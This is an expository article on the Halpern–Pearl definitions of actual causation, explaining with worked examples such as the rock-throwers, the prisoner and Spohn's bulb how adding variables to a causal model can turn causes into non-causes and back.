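# How Halpern–Pearl verdicts of actual causation change when variables are added to a causal model

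## Causal models and the three Halpern–Pearl definitions

Actual causation is the relation between two particular events when one brought about the other. Philosophers contrast it with general causation, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) illustrates actual causation with the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year. Such claims depend on how events actually unfolded, and people mostly make them afterwards. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021) adds that they matter a good deal for moral responsibility and legal liability.

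The Halpern–Pearl definitions are three closely related accounts of when a claim of actual causation is true. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the original definition in 2001 and an updated one in 2005. Halpern alone proposed the modified definition in 2015. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) rank the Halpern–Pearl approach as the most influential of its type, based on citation counts. The older definitions are still used alongside the newest. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, for example, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) work out the causes of engineering failures under all three. The field has not agreed on a definition of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes a universal mathematical definition as elusive.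 Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and thinks the most one can do is show that it is useful.

Under all three definitions, verdicts are relative to a causal model, which is a set of variables and the equations that link them. Adding one variable to a model of the same episode can change the verdict, even if everything the smaller model implied about its own variables stays true. Hitchcock lists as open questions when verdicts survive the addition or deletion of variables, and whether it is a fault in a definition if they do not.

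### Variables, equations and interventions

A causal model M has exogenous variables, whose values come from factors outside the model, and endogenous variables, whose values come from the model's equations. One can intervene only on the endogenous variables. Each endogenous variable X has one equation, which gives the value of X as a function of the values of the other variables. A context u is an assignment of values to the exogenous variables.

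In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl treat each equation as a separate mechanism that an outside action can alter without disturbing the rest. The equals sign therefore works like an assignment in a programming language: X = Y + U means that Y and U determine X, not that X and U determine Y. Most of the literature also assumes that models are acyclic, so the variables can be ordered with each depending only on earlier ones. In an acyclic model, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable, and so what actually happens.

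Caltais and colleagues have a pleasant small example. At a lock in Utrecht an underwater camera shows fish that want to pass. Members of the public who watch online can ring a virtual doorbell, and the lock operator can also watch the camera directly. Let PF = 1 if the public fails to raise the alert, OF = 1 if the operator fails to notice the fish, and EF = 1 if the electricity fails. Two further variables stand for the failure of the alert as a whole (AF) and the failure of the lock to open (LF):

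AF = PF ∧ OF

LF = EF ∨ AF

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Exogenous variables set the values of EF, PF and OF. When the public is not watching, the operator is watching, and the power is on, PF = 1, OF = 0 and EF = 0. Then AF = 0 and LF = 0, so the lock opens.

An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation. The intervention [AF←1] replaces the equation for AF with AF = 1. Solving the equations then gives LF = 1, so the lock stays shut. The standard notation for this result is (M, u) ⊨ [AF←1](LF = 1), read as "in model M and context u, if AF were set to 1, LF would be 1". OF is still 0, meaning the operator is still at the screen, because the intervention affects only AF and the variables downstream of it.

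Much of what follows relies on interventions on intermediate variables like AF. Caltais and colleagues justify such interventions by arguing that an intermediate variable in this sort of model represents a real event or subsystem that someone could tamper with or repair.

Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects. In Halpern and Pearl's example, if a model of burning wood has no variable for oxygen, or only an exogenous one, oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire. Someone investigating fires on Mount Everest might well want an endogenous oxygen variable, and the presence of oxygen may then turn out to be a cause.

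Halpern and Pearl answer the objection that defining causation with causal models is circular by saying that they never set out to reduce causation to something non-causal. The equations contain general causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition uses that knowledge to identify the causes of a particular fire. Identifying them is not trivial because, as Hitchcock stresses, a person can know every equation and every actual value in a model and still be unable to tell from it what the actual causes are.

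### The but-for test and the backup

The simplest definition comes from the law. An event X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome φ if both occurred and there is some other value x′ for which

(M, u) ⊨ [X←x′] ¬φ

where ¬ means "not". One changes X, holds nothing else fixed, and sees whether the outcome disappears.

According to Hitchcock, lawyers have known since at least 1925 that the but-for test is not enough to identify causes. In his first example, Suzy and Billy stand in front of a window with rocks in their hands. Billy lets Suzy go first. She throws and the window breaks. If she had not thrown, Billy would have. With ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's throw and WB for the window breaking, the equations are BT = ¬ST and WB = ST ∨ BT, and the actual value of ST is 1. If ST is set to 0, BT becomes 1 and WB is still 1. Suzy's throw is therefore not a but-for cause, although it is natural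 to judge that she broke the window. This is an example of preemption, in which one process causes the outcome and thereby forestalls a backup that would have caused it.

The philosopher David Lewis tried to repair the test in 1973 by accepting chains of dependence. If the outcome depends on some middle event, and the middle event depends on the candidate cause, then the candidate is a cause. The three-variable model of the window has no suitable middle event, but we can add one, a variable SF for the flight of Suzy's rock, with SF = ST and WB = SF ∨ BT. The flight depends on the throw. The breaking depends on the flight, because Billy decides by watching Suzy's arm and would not throw if her rock vanished in mid-air. Adding SF therefore makes Suzy's throw a cause on Lewis's definition, so verdicts of causation were already sensitive to added variables before Halpern and Pearl proposed their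 definitions.

Halpern and Pearl hold some variables fixed while changing the candidate cause. Billy did not throw, so BT is held at 0. Setting ST to 0 then makes WB 0, so whether the window breaks depends on Suzy's throw when BT is held fixed. The three definitions differ on which variables may be held fixed and at what values.

### The conditions AC1, AC2 and AC3

The candidate cause is X = x, where X is one or more variables. The outcome φ is any statement about the values of endogenous variables, including statements combined with "and", "or" and "not". Under each definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold.

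- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: the outcome depends on X in a specified way. Only this condition differs between the definitions.
- AC3: X is minimal. No proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes unnecessary conjuncts from causes. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. A single-variable cause consists of one variable's value, while a joint cause needs the values of several variables. Each conjunct of either kind of cause is called part of a cause.

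The original AC2 begins with a division of all the endogenous variables into two sets, Z and W, with X inside Z. In the gloss of Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Z makes up the causal path from X to the outcome, while the variables in W are off to the side. There must be some such division, some alternative value x′ for X and some values w for W such that

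(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w] ¬φ, and

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W←w, Z′←z\*] φ for every subset Z′ of Z,

where z\* stands for the values that the variables in Z′ actually had. Part (a) is the but-for test with W held at w. The values w need not be actual ones, and for that reason (a) is too permissive by itself: by rearranging the surroundings freely enough, one could make an outcome depend on events that had nothing to do with it. Part (b) limits the rearranging. Put X back to its actual value, leave the whole of W at w, and the outcome must return. It must return, moreover, even if one also puts any of the variables along the path back to their actual values. Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and explanations*, explain the purpose: fixing W may clear away side effects that mask the action of X, but it may not interfere with the causal process itself.

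The updated AC2 keeps (a) and strengthens (b). The outcome must now return when one holds any part of W at its chosen values and lets the rest of W behave as its equations dictate:

(bᵘ) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x, W′←w, Z′←z\*] φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

An example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted this change. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun, so D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and fires his own. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death, because when W = {B, C} is set to B = 1 and C = 0, the prisoner dies if A loads and survives if A does not. This verdict seems wrong, since B never fired. Condition (bᵘ) rules it out because if only C is held at 0 and B keeps its actual value, the prisoner survives even though A loads. No other choice of W makes A's loading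 a cause, since D depends on A only when B = 1 and C = 0.

In the modified definition Halpern took a simpler route and barred non-actual values from W altogether. There must be a set W of endogenous variables outside X, and an alternative x′, such that

(aᵐ) (M, u) ⊨ [X←x′, W←w\*] ¬φ,

where w\* stands for the values that the variables in W actually had. Nothing corresponding to (b) is necessary. Setting variables to the values they have anyway changes nothing, so once X goes back to x the outcome returns automatically. Halpern and Pass put the idea compactly: a cause is a but-for cause conditional on some fact that is true. Halpern's motive was the way people argue. To show that one rock-thrower and not another broke something, they point to what actually happened.

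The set W, its values and the alternative value x′ together form a witness to the causal claim. In an actual-value witness, every variable held fixed keeps its actual value. The modified definition allows only actual-value witnesses, while the older two also allow others that pass (b) or (bᵘ). In the window story, holding W = {BT} at its actual value 0 gives an actual-value witness, and Suzy's throw is a cause under all three definitions.

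A but-for cause is a cause under all three definitions, because W can be empty. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is by itself a cause under the original and updated ones. Suppose X₁, …, Xₖ form a joint cause under the modified definition. To show that X₁ alone is a cause under the older definitions, put X₂, …, Xₖ into W at their alternative values, along with the variables that the modified witness already held fixed. Changing X₁ then removes the outcome, as (a) requires. Restoring X₁ must also bring the outcome back. If it did not, changing some of the variables X₂, …, Xₖ would remove the outcome without changing X₁, while every other variable held fixed kept its actual value. The joint cause would then not be minimal, which contradicts AC3.

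The definitions differ in how many variables a cause can contain. Under the original definition, every cause contains only one variable, a result that Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, derived from the minimality condition. Halpern showed in 2008 that this does not always hold under the updated definition, although he and Pearl had claimed that it did. Under the modified definition, joint causes, which contain more than one variable, occur even in very simple cases.

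### Two rocks and three variables

The most discussed example in this literature is another story about Suzy and Billy. Both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it if hers had not.

The coarsest model has three endogenous variables, ST, BT and BS (the bottle shatters), with the equation BS = ST ∨ BT and a context in which ST = BT = 1. Neither throw is a but-for cause, since the other alone would shatter the bottle.

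Suzy's throw is a cause of the bottle shattering under both the original and updated definitions. For the original definition, we choose W = {BT}, set BT to 0 although its actual value is 1, and let x′ = 0. Condition (a) holds because BS = 0 when neither Suzy nor Billy throws. Condition (b) holds because BS = 1 when ST is restored to 1 and BT stays at 0, and resetting BS to its actual value of 1 changes nothing. The updated definition adds only the case in which BT returns to 1, and the bottle shatters there too. The same calculation with the names exchanged shows that Billy's throw is also a cause.

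The modified definition rules out the witness that sets BT to 0, because BT was actually 1. The sets that may be held fixed are the empty set, {BT}, {BS} and {BT, BS}. In every case, setting ST to 0 leaves BS at 1, because either Billy still throws or BS itself is held fixed. Suzy's throw alone is therefore not a cause, and by the same reasoning neither is Billy's. Setting both ST and BT to 0 gives BS = 0 with nothing held fixed, and the pair is minimal because neither throw passes by itself. The joint cause is therefore {ST = 1, BT = 1}, and each throw is part of it. It is the only cause besides the shattering itself, which all three definitions trivially count as its own cause unless a clause is added to exclude it.

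The verdicts change if the bottle is so thick that only two rocks together can break it:

| Definition | One rock suffices: BS = ST ∨ BT | Both rocks needed: BS = ST ∧ BT |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither throw is a cause | each throw is a cause |
| Original | each throw is a cause | each throw is a cause |
| Updated | each throw is a cause | each throw is a cause |
| Modified | the two throws are a joint cause | each throw is a cause |

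Halpern discusses the same pair of structures using an example in which lightning and an arsonist start a forest fire, and he sees merit in both the older definitions and the modified one. The older definitions count each of two sufficient events as a cause outright, which is arguably an advantage. The modified definition arguably has the advantage of distinguishing cases where either event would have been enough from cases where both were needed.

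Most people would say that Billy did not break the bottle, yet in this model his throw gets the same verdict as Suzy's under every definition. The equation and the actual values are symmetric in ST and BT, so, as Hitchcock observes, any account on which Suzy's throw is a cause must also count Billy's as one. The model fits equally well a different story in which the rocks strike together, and Halpern and Pearl remark that calling both throws causes is reasonable there. Distinguishing the two stories requires more variables, such as ones for whose rock hits.

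### Where the choice of variables enters

AC2 in each version opens with "there is a set W", and W may contain any endogenous variables in the model, including ones the causal claim doesn't mention. A new variable can be held fixed as part of W, so adding one can create a witness that did not exist before. The original and updated versions also have a second clause, "for every subset Z′ of Z", where Z is also drawn from the whole model. If the new variable is in Z, the outcome must still hold when that variable is put back to its actual value, so a witness that passed in the small model can fail in the larger one.

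The pattern of "there is" and "for every" in each definition also affects how hard causes are to compute. For a single-variable cause under the modified definition, a computer can check a guess of W and x′ with one quick calculation, and the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Under the original definition, the computer must also check the guess against every subset of Z, which puts the problem one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, the standard ranking of such problems by difficulty.

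Verdicts under the original and updated definitions also depend on which values the modeller allows each variable to take, including values that it never actually takes. Halpern considers two companies that pollute a river, A with 100 kilograms and B with 60, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A's dumping is a cause. Under the two older definitions, B's dumping is not a cause if A could only have dumped 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is a cause if A could also have dumped 50, because the fish would then have died only if B dumped its 60.

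Halpern and Pearl call this relativity to a model "a feature of our model, not a bug". They think it moves the dispute to the right question, which is which model better represents the aspects of the world that matter, and they note that people argue about this in courtrooms. Halpern concedes that the choice of model is to some extent subjective. The defence is persuasive when one model leaves out something relevant, as the three-variable model leaves out whose rock hit the bottle. It is less persuasive when two models agree about every intervention on the variables they share but still give opposite verdicts.

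## How an added variable turns a cause into a non-cause

In the three-variable model of the two rocks, Billy's throw gets the same verdict as Suzy's because no variable shows whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore added two variables. SH is 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH is 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations are now

SH = ST

BH = BT ∧ ¬SH

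BS = SH ∨ BH

Both children throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Substituting for SH and BH in the larger model gives BS = ST ∨ (BT ∧ ¬ST), which always has the same value as ST ∨ BT, the smaller model's equation for BS. The two models therefore give the same results for every intervention on ST, BT and BS, but different verdicts on whether Billy's throw was a cause.

### Why Billy's throw drops out

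In the three-variable model, the witness for Billy's throw under the original definition set ST to 0. Part (a) of the test still holds in the larger model because neither rock hits when ST and BT are both 0, so BS = 0. If BT then goes back to 1 while ST stays at 0, Billy's rock shatters the intact bottle. But part (b) has to hold for every subset Z′ of the variables on the path, which now include BH. The actual value of BH is 0, since Billy's rock never hit. When BH is set back to 0, the bottle stays whole even though Billy throws, so the witness fails.

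Other witnesses fail too. The bottle stays intact in part (a) only if SH is 0, so W must contain ST or SH, set to 0. W cannot contain BS, because holding BS at 0 would also keep the bottle from shattering in part (b). If BH is in W, its value is fixed whatever Billy does, so his throw makes no difference to the bottle. If BH is in Z, resetting it to 0 keeps the bottle intact, as before. Halpern points out that this argument depends on being free to reset some variables on the path and not others. If SH were reset to 1 along with BH, the bottle would shatter again, and the argument would no longer rule out Billy's throw as a cause.

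The updated definition only adds requirements to part (b), so these witnesses also fail under it. Suzy's throw remains a cause under both definitions because, with BT held at 0, the bottle shatters if and only if she throws, and it still shatters when she throws and SH is reset to its actual value of 1.

Under the modified definition, Billy's throw is not a cause by itself. SH is actually 1 and does not depend on BT, so setting BT to 0 leaves the bottle shattered whichever other variables are held at their actual values. His throw is also no longer part of a joint cause, as it was in the three-variable model. Holding BH at its actual value of 0 and setting ST to 0 gives BS = 0, so Suzy's throw is now a cause by itself, and the minimality condition AC3 rules out the pair as a joint cause. Halpern and Pass grant that holding variables at their actual values looks somewhat ad hoc at first, but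 they defend it as a way to isolate causation along one path by fixing the variables off that path.

### The idle pathway

The same reasoning applies to any outcome of the form N ∨ R, where the candidate cause X can affect the outcome only through N, and the actual values are N = 0 and R = 1. N represents a pathway that was inactive, and R represents whatever produced the outcome.

Part (a) requires a setting of W under which the outcome fails, so R must be 0 in that setting. X has no influence on R, so R is still 0 when X is restored to its actual value, and the outcome can then occur only if N is 1. If N is in W, it keeps its value from part (a), which must have been 0. If N is in Z, part (b) allows it to be reset to its actual value, which is also 0. The outcome fails in both cases, so X is not a cause under the original or the updated definition. It is not a cause under the modified definition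 either, because R was actually 1 and changing X cannot alter that. In a model without N, this reset is not available, so the witness may satisfy part (b).

In the example of the two rocks, N is BH and R is SH. The prisoner example, D = (A ∧ B) ∨ C, has the same form. Under the original definition, A's loading of B's gun was a cause of the death, although only C fired. If we add the variable E = A ∧ B, which represents death by B's gun, the equation for D becomes D = E ∨ C. A's loading can then affect the prisoner only through E, and E was 0, so A's loading is no longer a cause. Halpern takes this to show that, with a better model, the original definition might not have needed its 2005 repair.

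*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2010) suggests that added variables change verdicts only if they change the layout of the paths in the model. If lightning or a match starts a forest fire, adding a variable for a small brush fire along the way only lengthens an existing path. The hit variables, by contrast, create a new path, from Suzy's throw through SH and BH to the bottle. Adding E creates no new path, since A, B and C each have one route to the prisoner's death both before and after, but it still changes the verdict on A under the original definition. The example therefore shows that the suggestion does not carry over to that definition. It does not refute Halpern and Hitchcock, who were using the updated definition, under which A's loading was never a cause.

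Caltais and colleagues found the same pattern in the Utrecht lock with the fish doorbell. Suppose that the electricity fails and the public fails to ring, but the operator is watching, so EF = 1, PF = 1 and OF = 0. In a model without a variable for the alert, the lock's failure is LF = EF ∨ (PF ∧ OF). This equation has the same form as the prisoner's, and the public's failure is a cause under the original definition. Adding the variable AF = PF ∧ OF for the alert's failure makes the public's failure a non-cause, because the alert did not fail.

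Caltais and colleagues study fault trees, diagrams in which engineers break a system failure down into component failures joined by "and" and "or" gates. Engineers usually treat two trees as equivalent if the same combinations of component failures bring the system down. Caltais and colleagues compare the tree that has the AF gate with an equivalent one in which every gate between PF and the lock has the value 1. The formula (EF ∨ PF) ∧ (EF ∨ OF) gives such a tree. Both "or" gates are at 1 because the electricity has failed, so resetting them to their actual values cannot block the effect of PF, and PF = 1 is a cause under the original definition. Adding an intermediate variable therefore removes a cause only if that variable actually had the value 0.

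Under the updated definition, PF = 1 is not a cause in either tree, although some other pairs of equivalent trees still get different verdicts. The modified definition always gives equivalent trees the same verdicts when the causes are component failures. Caltais and colleagues do not regard the differences as a defect, because an intervention on a gate can represent the possibility that the gate fails while everything feeding into it works, due to a source of failure the engineers overlooked.

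### One equation, two stories

Halpern generalizes from examples like these. When a definition gives a strange verdict, he looks for a second story that fits the same equation and in which the verdict seems right. If there is one, he argues, the problem is in the original model, which is too coarse to distinguish the two stories.

His first case comes from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A bulb C can draw on power at A or at B, and S is a switch. When S = 0, the route from A is live, and when S = 1, the route from B is live:

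C = (¬S ∧ A) ∨ (S ∧ B)

In the actual situation, A = B = S = 1, so the bulb is on, powered by B, and A is disconnected. The original and updated definitions still count A = 1 as a cause of the light. This is because, with S held at 0, the bulb is on if and only if A is 1, and when S returns to 1, the power at B keeps the bulb on.

In Halpern's second story, B is the switch. When B = 1, the bulb lights if A or S is on. When B = 0, it lights only if A is on and S is off. Written out, this is

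C = (B ∧ (A ∨ S)) ∨ (¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S)

and it agrees with Spohn's equation for all eight combinations of values. Here A = 1 does seem to be a cause, since A and S both feed the mechanism that lit the bulb.

To separate the stories, Halpern adds a variable for each way the bulb can come on. For Spohn's story, these are D = ¬S ∧ A and E = S ∧ B, with C = D ∨ E. A can affect the bulb only through D, and D = 0, so A = 1 is not a cause. For the story in which B is the switch, the added variables are D′ = B ∧ (A ∨ S) and E′ = ¬B ∧ A ∧ ¬S, with C = D′ ∨ E′. Here A acts through D′, which is actually 1. When S is held at 0, D′ takes the same value as A. Resetting D′ to 1 or E′ to 0 leaves the bulb on, so A = 1 remains a cause.

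Halpern calls such additions "structuring" variables, because they help a person structure a causal story. In his 2015 paper, he says the modified definition handles Spohn's example without them. This is true in the sense that A = 1 is not a cause by itself. But A = 1 is still part of a joint cause in the four-variable model, because setting both A and S to 0 puts the light out and setting either one alone to 0 does not. A = 1 is no longer part of any cause only when the model includes D, which can be held at 0.

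In Brad Weslake's example, a lamp has three switches, A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. The original and updated definitions count A as a cause of the lamp being on, even though A seems irrelevant, because if B is moved to 1, the lamp is on with A at 1 and off with A at 0. In Halpern's second story, the lamp is on if there is some position that no switch occupies. With three switches and three positions this is the same condition, but A's position now matters, because A helps to leave position 0 empty. Variables TWO(i), for "at least two switches are at i", fit Weslake's story, and variables NOT(i), for "no switch is at i", fit Halpern's.

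| Example and candidate | Added variables | Original | Updated | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rocks, Billy's throw | none | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |
| | SH, BH | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Prisoner, A's loading | none | cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| | E | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| Spohn's bulb, A = 1 | none | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |
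| | D, E | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| | D′, E′ | cause | cause | part of a joint cause |
| Weslake's lamp, A = 1 | none | cause | cause | not a cause |
| | TWO(i) | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
| | NOT(i) | cause | cause | cause |

Clark Glymour and colleagues describe five people on a ranch who vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay at the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so they all go on the round-up. Without added variables, the updated definition makes all five votes causes, including the three against. Halpern adds a variable for each of the three rules, recording whether it applied and what outcome it gave. The three campfire votes then stop being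 causes, because they had counted only through their potential to trigger the second rule, which did not apply. He also restates the voting procedure as two different rules that give the same result as the original three for every combination of votes. With variables for those two rules instead, all five votes remain causes.

### Principle or hindsight?

In each of these examples the modeller knew the wanted verdict before choosing the variables, which is a reason for suspicion. One of Halpern's theorems adds to it. Whenever a single event is a cause under the original definition but not under the updated one, he can add variables so that it is no longer a cause under the original definition, without changing any relation among the old variables. The proof builds a new variable for each witness that needs blocking. For the prisoner, it produces a variable N, different from E, that is 1 only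 when A loads, B shoots and C does not. Halpern calls the resulting model unnatural, but N removes A's loading from the causes just as well as E does, so the fact that a variable gives the right verdict shows very little.

Halpern's main safeguard, which he credits Hitchcock with stressing, is that it must be possible to intervene on any added variable. In Spohn's example, D must therefore be something separate that normally follows from A and S but might not, as when a connection is faulty. If D were just shorthand for "A is on and S is off", nobody could set it to 0 while A was on and S was off. Halpern and Hitchcock give "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly" as a pair that breaks the rule, because no intervention could make the second true and the first false. They also warn against replacing SH and BH with one variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does.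 Such a variable cannot represent neither rock hitting, and without that possibility the shattering never depends on Suzy's throw.

This requirement makes the added equations testable. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once the variables are chosen, which equations are correct is an objective matter. An engineer could test the equations on a physical circuit that obeys Spohn's equation, without any opinion about what caused the light. With A, B and S all on, the engineer would disable whichever component is carrying the current, then move S to 0. If D and E describe the circuit, the disabled component was E, so the route from A carries the current instead and the bulb lights. If D′ and E′ describe it, the disabled component was D′, which would have carried the current in both positions of S, so the bulb stays dark.

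The examples do not all pass equally well. In the rock-throwing example, someone could catch Billy's rock in mid-air, and witnesses can report whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to evidence in a murder trial about which side of the body a bullet entered. Halpern and Pearl also built a model with a separate variable for whether the bottle has shattered by each moment, and it gives the same verdict, that Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. In the prisoner example, E passes if it means that a bullet from B's gun kills the prisoner, but not if it only means that A loaded and B shot. In the ranch example, whoever counts the votes could ignore a rule that applies. Weslake's lamp is the weakest case. Halpern says that TWO(i) and NOT(i) are meaningful even if nothing physical corresponds to them, but then it is hard to see what intervening on them would involve.

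Whether a variable is sufficiently separate from the others may depend on what the modeller treats as possible. McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, describes two lamps on one switch, with a single copper wire that can close only one circuit at a time. If the wiring is fixed, the lamps can't both be on, and they should share a variable. If someone could add a second wire, each lamp needs its own variable. Similarly, D is separate from A and S only if the modeller treats faulty connections as possible. Under the requirement of intervention, the modeller therefore still chooses how much of the background to hold fixed.

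In a harder example from Halpern, lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have burned down the forest, and neither came first. L = 1 means that the lightning strikes, and MD = 1 means that the match is dropped. Adding the variable B = ¬L ∧ MD and defining the fire as L ∨ B creates another idle pathway. B = 0, and the match is neither a cause nor part of one under any of the three definitions. The mirror-image variable, L ∧ ¬MD, would make the lightning a non-cause instead. Halpern considers this a feature. He argues that by including only B, the modeller shows that all they want to know about how the fire came about is whether it was due to the lightning.

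That defence concedes too much, since an arsonist's lawyer could claim the same interest. The requirement of intervention suggests a stricter answer. If B means that the match's flame sets the forest alight, then B was 1 in a fire that both started, so the equation for B is false. If B means that the match alone started the fire, then B is not properly separate from L. Billy's rock is different because it did arrive too late to hit an intact bottle. On this reading, a structuring variable is legitimate when it stands for a distinct event and its equation is true of that event, and the symmetric fire has no such variable.

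Rosenberg and Glymour make a related complaint in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name. They accept that the plain modified definition gets the model with hit variables right. But its witness is a world in which Suzy does not throw, Billy throws accurately, and his rock still does not hit, although the story assumes that it would have. When Halpern adds the requirement that witnesses be reasonably normal, he has to say that this world is not so abnormal, and they paraphrase his reasoning as "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p". They are objecting to his use of normality, and the plain definition can treat the missed hit as an intervention on BH. Still, a modeller who picks B to clear the arsonist is open to the same charge. Rosenberg and Glymour are more confident about machines of known design, where they think it is a matter of fact which component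 failures produced a wrong output. For these machines, a modeller can use the parts list to choose the variables before asking about causes.

It can also be too easy to find a story that justifies a model. Ned Hall considered a model in which B copies A and E copies D, and A and D are both 1. Replacing A with a variable X that is 1 when A and D agree makes B equal 1 exactly when X and D are equal, so D = 1 counts as a cause of B = 1, a result Hall called "plainly silly". Halpern answers with a story about polling. One pollster learns that Edward prefers the Democrats, another learns only that Betty and Edward have the same preference, and a clerk works out Betty's preference from the two reports. In that story, the report about Edward helps cause the record about Betty. The reply is fair, but it defends the model only for cases where information really travelled that way.

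Philosophers who want to say what caused what without mentioning a model face a further difficulty. According to McDonald, most of them say that one event caused another if it did so in at least one apt model, and there is no complete account of what makes a model apt. On that approach, adding SH and BH is not enough to show that Billy's throw was not a cause, because it is still a cause in the three-variable model under the older definitions. One must also show that the three-variable model is not apt, and a test of accuracy alone cannot show this, because everything the model implies about the throws and the bottle is true.

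Halpern avoids this problem by keeping causation relative to a model, but he concedes that the choice of variables can be abused. He advises including variables for the mechanism, particularly when there is more than one, though only as a heuristic. The lack of a definite procedure matters most when no person is there to judge which variables to include. In work by Ilan Beer and colleagues on tracing software errors, the program's specification fixes the variables, and some of their examples get the right verdict only under the updated definition. Halpern does not see how to automate an analysis that relies on extra variables without a principled way to generate them.

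## How an added variable turns a non-cause into a cause

A switch sends current through one of two circuits, and either circuit lights the same lamp. Let S be the position of the switch, 0 or 1, and let Y = 1 if the lamp is on. In a model with only these two variables, Y = 1 whatever S is, so S = 1 is not a cause of Y = 1 under any of the Halpern–Pearl definitions. This fits the usual judgement that such a switch only selects which circuit lights the lamp.

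Now add a variable for each circuit:

C₁ = S

C₂ = ¬S

Y = C₁ ∨ C₂

With S = 1, the actual values are C₁ = 1, C₂ = 0 and Y = 1. The larger model is a conservative extension of the smaller one, meaning that the two give the same results for every intervention on the old variables, so the lamp is still on whether we set S to 0 or 1. But we can now hold C₂ at its actual value of 0. If we then set S to 0, C₁ is also 0, so both circuits are dead and the lamp goes out. Because C₂ keeps its actual value, this is an actual-value witness, and S = 1 is a cause of the light under all three definitions.

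The idle variable C₂ has the opposite effect to BH, the variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle. Billy could affect the bottle only through BH, so restoring BH to 0 in part (b) removed his throw from the causes. The switch has another route to the lamp, through C₁, and holding C₂ at 0 in part (a) disables the backup while leaving that route open. An idle variable therefore counts against a candidate that can act only through it, but in favour of one that acted by another route and kept the variable idle.

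### The railway switch

Halpern and Pearl discuss a railway example from Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch, so an approaching train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. If a single variable T represents which track the train takes, the flip (F = 1) is not a cause of the arrival (A = 1), because the train arrives for both values of T. If T is replaced by two variables, LT for whether the train is on the left track and RT for whether it is on the right, the flip is a cause. The witness holds LT at 0 and sets F to 0, which leaves the train on neither track, so it does not arrive.

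Halpern and Pearl argue that a change of representation can and should be able to turn a non-cause into a cause. In their view, the two-variable model represents a different situation, in which the tracks are independent mechanisms and one can fail while the other works. The variable T, by contrast, has no value for a train that is on neither track. They think causal models are most useful for abnormal circumstances such as a broken track, and that calling the flip a cause should not seem odd to anyone considering such a breakdown. A modeller who considers breakdowns irrelevant can disallow every setting in which the train is not on the track that the switch selects, which makes the flip a non-cause again.

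This defence depends on what LT = 0 means. In the story the left track was in perfect order, and LT was 0 only because the train went the other way. One can represent breakdowns more directly with variables LI and RI, which are 1 if the left and right tracks are intact:

A = (F ∧ RI) ∨ (¬F ∧ LI)

Both tracks are intact, so the train arrives whatever the engineer does. Under the original and updated definitions the flip is a cause, since with LI at 0 the train arrives only if the engineer flips the switch. Under the modified definition LI must stay at 1, and the flip is not a cause by itself but is part of a joint cause, together with the left track being intact. This result is strange because the train never used the left track. The modified definition thus gives three different verdicts on the flip, depending on whether the model omits the tracks, includes where the train went, or includes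 the condition of the tracks.

### The same witness for Suzy

Under the modified definition, adding the hit variables SH and BH makes Suzy's throw a cause by itself instead of part of a joint cause. Most people want that verdict, and Halpern obtains it by holding BH at its actual value of 0.

Suppose the modeller now treats Billy's throw as exogenous. Without the hit variables, the bottle shatters whatever Suzy does, so her throw is not a cause. With them, the equations are SH = ST, BH = ¬SH and BS = SH ∨ BH. These match the equations for the lamp, with SH in place of C₁ and BH in place of C₂, except that BH depends on Suzy's throw through SH. The same witness makes her throw a cause. Anyone who accepts that witness for Suzy because Billy's rock did not hit has equal reason to accept it for the switch, since no current flowed through the second circuit.

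Adding variables for timing can make an event that delays an outcome a cause of that outcome. In an example that Halpern and Pearl credit to Hitchcock, a noise makes Suzy throw slightly later than she would have, though still before Billy. The expanded model has one variable for her rock hitting at the earlier moment, one for its hitting at the later moment, and one for Billy's rock hitting after that. Only the second is actually 1. Holding the other two at 0 and removing the noise keeps the bottle from shattering, because Suzy's rock, no longer delayed, cannot hit at the later moment. The noise is therefore a cause of the shattering under all three definitions.

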